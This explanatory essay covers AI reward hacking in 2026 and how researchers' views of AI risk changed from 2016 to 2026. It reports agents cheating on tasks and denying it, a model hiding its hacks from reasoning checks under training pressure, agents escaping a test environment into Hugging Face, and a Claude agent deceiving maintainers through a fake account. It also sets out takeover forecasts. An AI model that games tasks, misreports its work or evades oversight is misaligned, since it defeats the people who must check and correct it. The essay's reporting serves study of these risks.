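Amodei and colleagues expected reward hacking to become more common as agents and their environments became more complex. It is now common enough that Gray Swan, a security company, ranks AI models by it. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched on 1 December 2026, measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. The table gives results for eight of the 20 models. The figures for the Claude models, Grok and Gemini 3.8 Flash come from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше,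 ніж конкуренти* (2026).

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Some of the most capable models cheat least, so cheating doesn't simply increase with capability, and developers can evidently reduce it. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Gray Swan ran each variant of a scenario only five times, so the gap between the two GPT models is too small to mean much. Gray Swan also counts some behavior as cheating that "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" would not have called reward hacking. For example, an agent asked to free up storage deleted a file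 that another team was using, which is closer to the paper's side-effect example of a robot breaking a vase.

A low score could also mean that a model cheats in ways the test doesn't detect. Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, addressed part of this problem by planting detectable loopholes in coding tasks, much like the trip wires of 2016, so that spotting the cheating doesn't require a human or AI judge. Asking the model whether it cheated is unreliable. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reported that the UK's AI Security Institute found that all five models it tested on cybersecurity tasks cheated and that most would not admit it.

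Reading a model's written reasoning can help, but training can make it unreliable as evidence. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small training run, separate from any production model, that put pressure on what the model wrote in its reasoning. Signs of reward hacking in the model's solutions rose by 26%, while hacking-related terms in its writing fell by 61%. The share of hacks it never mentioned, which someone checking the reasoning would have missed, rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

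In a comparable run without this pressure, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, so the pressure was probably the cause. This is another example of Goodhart's law, because open talk of cheating was a useful measure until training acted on it.

The 2016 list did not include the spread of cheating among agents that work together. For *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. When the agents knew that any work passing the visible tests would count, 33% cheated in the first round, before they had seen anyone else's work. Among those who saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated. Even when an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% cheated, so catching one agent may not stop the others. This problem is new and came with more capable agents, but researchers found it by testing, so the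 experiments support both sides of the argument about the framing of "Concrete Problems in AI Safety".

Reward hacking has also caused harm outside experiments. According to InternetUA, a group of OpenAI agents trying to complete a cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026 escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" had proposed isolating agents from their reward signal in a sandbox as one remedy, but warned that such careful engineering would not catch every bug.

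## Did the answers reflect what machine learning researchers thought?

A survey of machine learning researchers had closed six weeks before Dean called fear of an AI apocalypse "completely made-up". It suggests that his lack of worry was common among them, but that few would have described the fear that way.

### The 2016 survey

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports a survey of people who had published in 2015 at NIPS or ICML, two leading machine learning conferences. Of the 1,634 people contacted, 352 (21%) replied between 3 May and 28 June 2016. Most respondents worked in universities, and about a fifth in industry.

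One question was when "high-level machine intelligence" would arrive, meaning that unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined forecast gave it a 10% chance of arriving within nine years and a 50% chance within 45, by about 2061. Respondents disagreed widely. The combined forecast was 30 years for those who had been undergraduates in Asia and 74 for those from North America.

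The dates also depended heavily on the wording. The survey asked some respondents instead when machines would be able to do every *occupation* better and more cheaply than people. This should happen no later than machines beating people at every task, but the forecast for a 50% chance was 122 years, 77 years longer than the forecast for tasks. Such a large gap between similar questions suggests that many respondents had no settled view.

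Grace and colleagues also asked how such machines would affect humanity in the long run. The median respondent gave a 5% probability to an "extremely bad" outcome, such as human extinction, and 20% to an extremely good one. Forty-eight percent thought society should give more priority to research on minimizing AI's risks, and 12% thought it should give less.

### Was the fear "made-up"?

A median of 5% means that at least half the respondents answered 5% or more. Someone who thought the fear was baseless would presumably have answered zero or nearly zero. A researcher who accepted both the 5% and the 50% chance of such machines within 45 years should see a 2.5% chance that the machines arrive by then and turn out extremely badly, assuming the outcome doesn't depend on the date.

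But the 5% is a rough number. "Extremely bad" could cover disasters short of extinction, and people asked to divide probability among five outcomes may give the last one a small round number without much thought. A third of the respondents had thought little or very little about when such machines would arrive. Their answers are better evidence that they wouldn't rule out a catastrophe than that they had estimated its probability.

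The survey also had a more direct test of Dean's phrase. It included an excerpt from an argument by Stuart Russell, a Berkeley professor who co-wrote the standard AI textbook. It was the problem of the cleaning robot's vase on a larger scale: a highly capable system could do enormous harm if its objective omitted something people care about. Respondents then judged the problem he described:

| Is it an important problem? | Share | How valuable is work on it now, compared with other problems in the field? | Share |
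|---|---|---|---|
| Not a real problem | 11% | Much less valuable | 22% |
| Not important | 19% | Less valuable | 41% |
| Moderately important | 31% | As valuable | 28% |
| Important | 34% | More valuable | 7% |
| Among the most important | 5% | Much more valuable | 1.4% |

Only 11% thought the problem wasn't real, and 70% thought it was at least moderately important. But 63% thought working on it now was less valuable than working on other problems. The most common view seems to have been that the danger was real in principle but could wait. Dean's "not worried" fits that view well. His "completely made-up" puts him with the 11% if he meant long-term risk in general and not just the film plot.

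The respondents may have felt little urgency partly because many of them doubted that AI would improve very suddenly. According to the "intelligence explosion" argument, AI that does AI research would quickly become far better than people at everything. Half of the respondents thought there was at most a 40% chance that this argument was broadly correct.

### The researchers who didn't answer

Nearly four in five of the researchers contacted didn't reply, and their views may have been different. Grace and colleagues tried to prevent this bias by keeping the survey to 12 minutes, paying respondents and leaving the subject out of the invitation. But some of the team worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which Nick Bostrom directed. Sceptics who recognised the name may have ignored the email, which would make the field look more concerned than it was.

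The survey team compared respondents with a random sample of 399 authors who had not replied and called the differences small, though some were not that small. Non-respondents averaged 4,528 citations and 11.1 years in the field, against 2,741 and 8.6 for respondents, so the survey underrepresented senior researchers such as Dean. Seniority and citations didn't predict when people expected high-level machine intelligence, but the paper doesn't report whether they predicted views on risk.

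Even so, "made-up" is unlikely to have been the majority view among all the authors, including those who didn't respond. For half of all the authors to think Russell's problem wasn't real, about 61% of the non-respondents would have had to think so, compared with 11% of the respondents. The level of support for more safety research is less certain. If only a third of the non-respondents wanted more of it, the true figure would be about 36%, not 48%.

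### What prominent researchers said

Andrew Ng, who had helped start Google Brain and was at Baidu by 2016, was the best-known sceptic. He compared worrying about long-term AI risks to worrying about overpopulation on Mars, which could happen one day but is far off. Conn replied that solving overpopulation now would save people from worrying about it later, though she accepted that planning ahead has drawbacks.

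Ng later went further. In early 2017, Clark described in *Issue 29* of his newsletter a lecture in which Ng complained of an "evil AI hype circle", where exaggerated fears bring in funding, the funding supports groups that fight evil AI, and their work creates more hype. Ng called this "a massive misallocation of resources" and thought it distracted people from job losses. He may have been right about the incentives, but they don't show whether the danger is real, and AI companies also had an incentive to play down the danger.

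In mid-2016, Yann LeCun, Facebook's head of AI research, argued that people smart enough to build superhuman machines would probably not be "stupid enough to give them infinite power to destroy humanity". This assumes that machines will only have the power people choose to give them, but in July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without anyone choosing to give them access.

Not all of Google's leaders were as dismissive as Dean. In June 2016 Eric Schmidt, executive chairman of Google's parent company, Alphabet, wrote a Fortune article called "Let's Stop Freaking Out About Artificial Intelligence". He wrote it with Sebastian Thrun, who had started Google's self-driving car project and was by then chairman of the education company Udacity. According to Crowe (2016), in *Google*, they thought doomsday scenarios were "worth thoughtful consideration" but that excitement about AI's possibilities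 far outweighed them. They pointed out that people had once feared electricity and the Kodak camera. Both technologies turned out well, though, so they can't show that every such fear is mistaken.

John Giannandrea, Google's head of search and AI, sounded much more like Dean. Huddleston (2017), in *Google's AI Chief Is 'Definitely Not Worried About the AI Apocalypse'*, quoted him as calling the leap to talk of superhuman intelligence "unwarranted and borderline irresponsible". He argued that AI systems were not nearly as general as a four-year-old child. Like Dean's point about narrow systems, this doesn't settle what more general systems might do.

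Russell was the most outspoken of the concerned researchers. In an interview that Clark quoted, he said the arguments for ignoring the issue "fail in such straightforward ways" that they seemed to come from defensiveness. He compared his colleagues to famous nuclear physicists who had denied that their field could lead to weapons. The comparison shows that experts can wrongly dismiss a danger from their own work, but it doesn't show that AI researchers had done so.

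Some researchers at the leading labs shared Russell's concerns. Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind, had called AI his "number 1 risk for this century" in a 2011 interview. In October 2016 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit focused on long-term risk, listed nine leading researchers who had expressed such concerns, including Legg, Google Brain's Geoffrey Hinton, and Ilya Sutskever, who had left Google Brain to co-found OpenAI.

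### Hinton's view at the time

Hinton belonged on MIRI's list, although MIRI was raising money when it published the list and so had a reason to include as many famous names as it could. In a November 2015 New Yorker profile of Bostrom, Raffi Khatchadourian reported hearing Hinton tell Bostrom that he was "in the camp that is hopeless". Hinton expected political systems to use AI to terrorize people, which is a fear of misuse. He also doubted that people could control a more capable AI, because less intelligent things did not have a good track record of controlling more intelligent ones.

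When Bostrom asked why he still did the research, Hinton answered that the prospect of discovery was "too sweet". He thought AI of that kind was decades away, so he behaved much like the survey's typical respondent, accepting the danger and carrying on with other work.

Google Brain's head and its most famous scientist therefore disagreed about whether the fear had any basis. Reports of the AMA include only Dean's view, and a reader who took it as the whole team's would have been misled.

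### The White House events and other AMAs

Long-term risk was also an awkward subject in official settings. Conn watched all four White House AI symposia in the summer of 2016 and noticed how often researchers insisted on discussing only short-term issues. Yet many of the problems they described in their own work involved control, transparency and bias, which matter for advanced AI too. Conn gave no count, and she worked for the Future of Life Institute, so she would have been listening for this. But her impression fits the survey, where most respondents accepted Russell's problem and most thought it could wait.

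Earlier guests on Reddit had been more willing to discuss superintelligence. In March 2015 Jürgen Schmidhuber, a pioneer of neural networks, told r/MachineLearning that there was probably no lasting way to control systems much smarter than humans. He hoped there would be few conflicts, because such systems would mostly be interested in one another, just as people are more interested in other people than in ants.

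Stephen Hawking used ants to make the opposite point in his AMA on r/science, whose answers appeared that October. Someone building a hydroelectric dam may have nothing against ants and still flood an anthill. The real risk, he wrote, "isn't malice but competence", because a superintelligent system would be very good at achieving its goals, which might not match ours. Hawking was a physicist, not a machine learning expert, but his argument is close to Russell's and is a good reply to Schmidhuber because it shows how an indifferent system could still harm us.

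MIRI's list also included Schmidhuber, so not everyone on it was a pessimist. His answer shows that a leading researcher had treated loss of control as a real prospect on r/MachineLearning more than a year before Dean called the fear made-up.

### How opinion had moved by 2026

Views on timing changed little at first. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Horowitz, 2022) reports a survey from late 2019 in which researchers gave human-level machine intelligence a 50% chance of arriving by 2060. Newly contacted researchers had similar beliefs to those who answered in 2016.

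A much larger survey of 2,778 researchers followed in 2023. According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), 1,321 of them estimated the probability that future AI would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The median was again 5%, but the mean was 16.2%, so a minority must have given much higher figures. The matching medians don't prove that opinion had stayed the same, because the 2016 question was about the effects of machines that outperform people at everything, while the 2023 question was about AI advances in general.

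The larger change since then is that researchers expect trouble sooner. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 leading researchers from universities and companies in August and September 2025. Twenty of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks. This is the process behind the intelligence explosion that half the 2016 respondents had thought unlikely. The sample is small and the interviewers chose whom to approach, so the share may not hold for the whole field.

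In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that AI development might accelerate "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development, but they did not ask for an immediate slowdown. Sutskever and John Schulman, a co-author of "Concrete Problems", added comments in support. The signatories were not a random sample.

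In the newest survey, more than half of the AI researchers questioned wanted to slow or stop the development of the most advanced AI, according to *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026), published in November. The comparable question in 2016 was only whether society should prioritize safety research more, and slightly less than half said yes. How well the new figure represents the field depends on who was willing to answer.

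Google's researchers and executives also talk differently now. In August 2026 Lila Ibrahim, chief AI readiness officer at Google DeepMind, the lab that absorbed Google Brain, said of the chance that AI will cause human extinction, "It's not zero" (Royle, 2026, *Google DeepMind chief AI officer warns the odds of AI wiping out…*). She added that anything more precise would be a guess. Her claim is modest, but it is inconsistent with calling the fear completely made-up. Her colleague Neel Nanda, a research scientist, put the chance at 10% or more and called that "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*.

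### The 2026 Hinton Lectures

Two people already mentioned gave some of the starkest warnings. On 9–11 November 2026, Hinton hosted a lecture series in Toronto by Paul Christiano, another co-author of "Concrete Problems", who had just joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation.

Christiano began by saying that there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. He meant that AI systems would pursue their own goals and people could no more stop them than an ordinary person could stop the US military. He reportedly put the risk at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible (Wells, 2026, *Driverless*). He put the risk for the next year alone at about 10% (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*).

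These numbers are one person's judgement, and Christiano isn't typical because he has worked on this danger for years. They are also easy to exaggerate. Wells summarised the message as AI probably killing most of us, but Christiano said only that an AI accident was the most likely cause of death for most people in the room, which can be true even if its probability is well below half.

Christiano supported his warning with a recent case from a test by the UK's AI Security Institute. The journalist Shivaune Field (2026) recounts in *'Sock puppets'* that a Claude agent posted malicious code on GitHub to complete a task. When the project's maintainers got in its way, the agent hid what it had done and used a fake user to vouch for the code. This is a real example of AI resisting human correction, which researchers could only imagine in 2016, though an agent that deceives a few people is very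 far from one that could take over the world.

Hinton told the audience that for most of his career he and his peers had assumed it would be good for neural networks to become more intelligent than people. He now thinks nobody knows how to keep superintelligence under control. His reason has hardly changed since 2015. He said that, in nature, less intelligent beings rarely control smarter ones. His timeline has changed most, and he now thinks superintelligence is closer than he ever believed.

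### Researchers who remain unconvinced

In their 2025 interviews, Field and colleagues found that academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than researchers at the leading companies. Company researchers may be better informed because they see the newest systems first, but they also work among people who expect AI to transform the world, and their employers benefit from that expectation.

LeCun hadn't changed his mind by October 2024, when he told the Wall Street Journal that the idea of AI soon threatening humanity was "complete B.S."

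Some of the disagreement is about how to ask the question. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticised the 2023 survey, whose 5% figure had led to headlines about AI wiping out humanity. The survey question also covered permanent disempowerment, which those headlines left out.

Researchers at University College London asked more than 4,000 AI researchers in over 90 countries an open question, "What worries you most about AI?", instead of asking for probabilities. They concluded in UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that existential threats were not what concerned respondents. This is good evidence that extinction is not the main worry for most of the field. But a researcher could give extinction a 5% chance and still name a more immediate worry, such as misinformation, so both surveys could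 be right.
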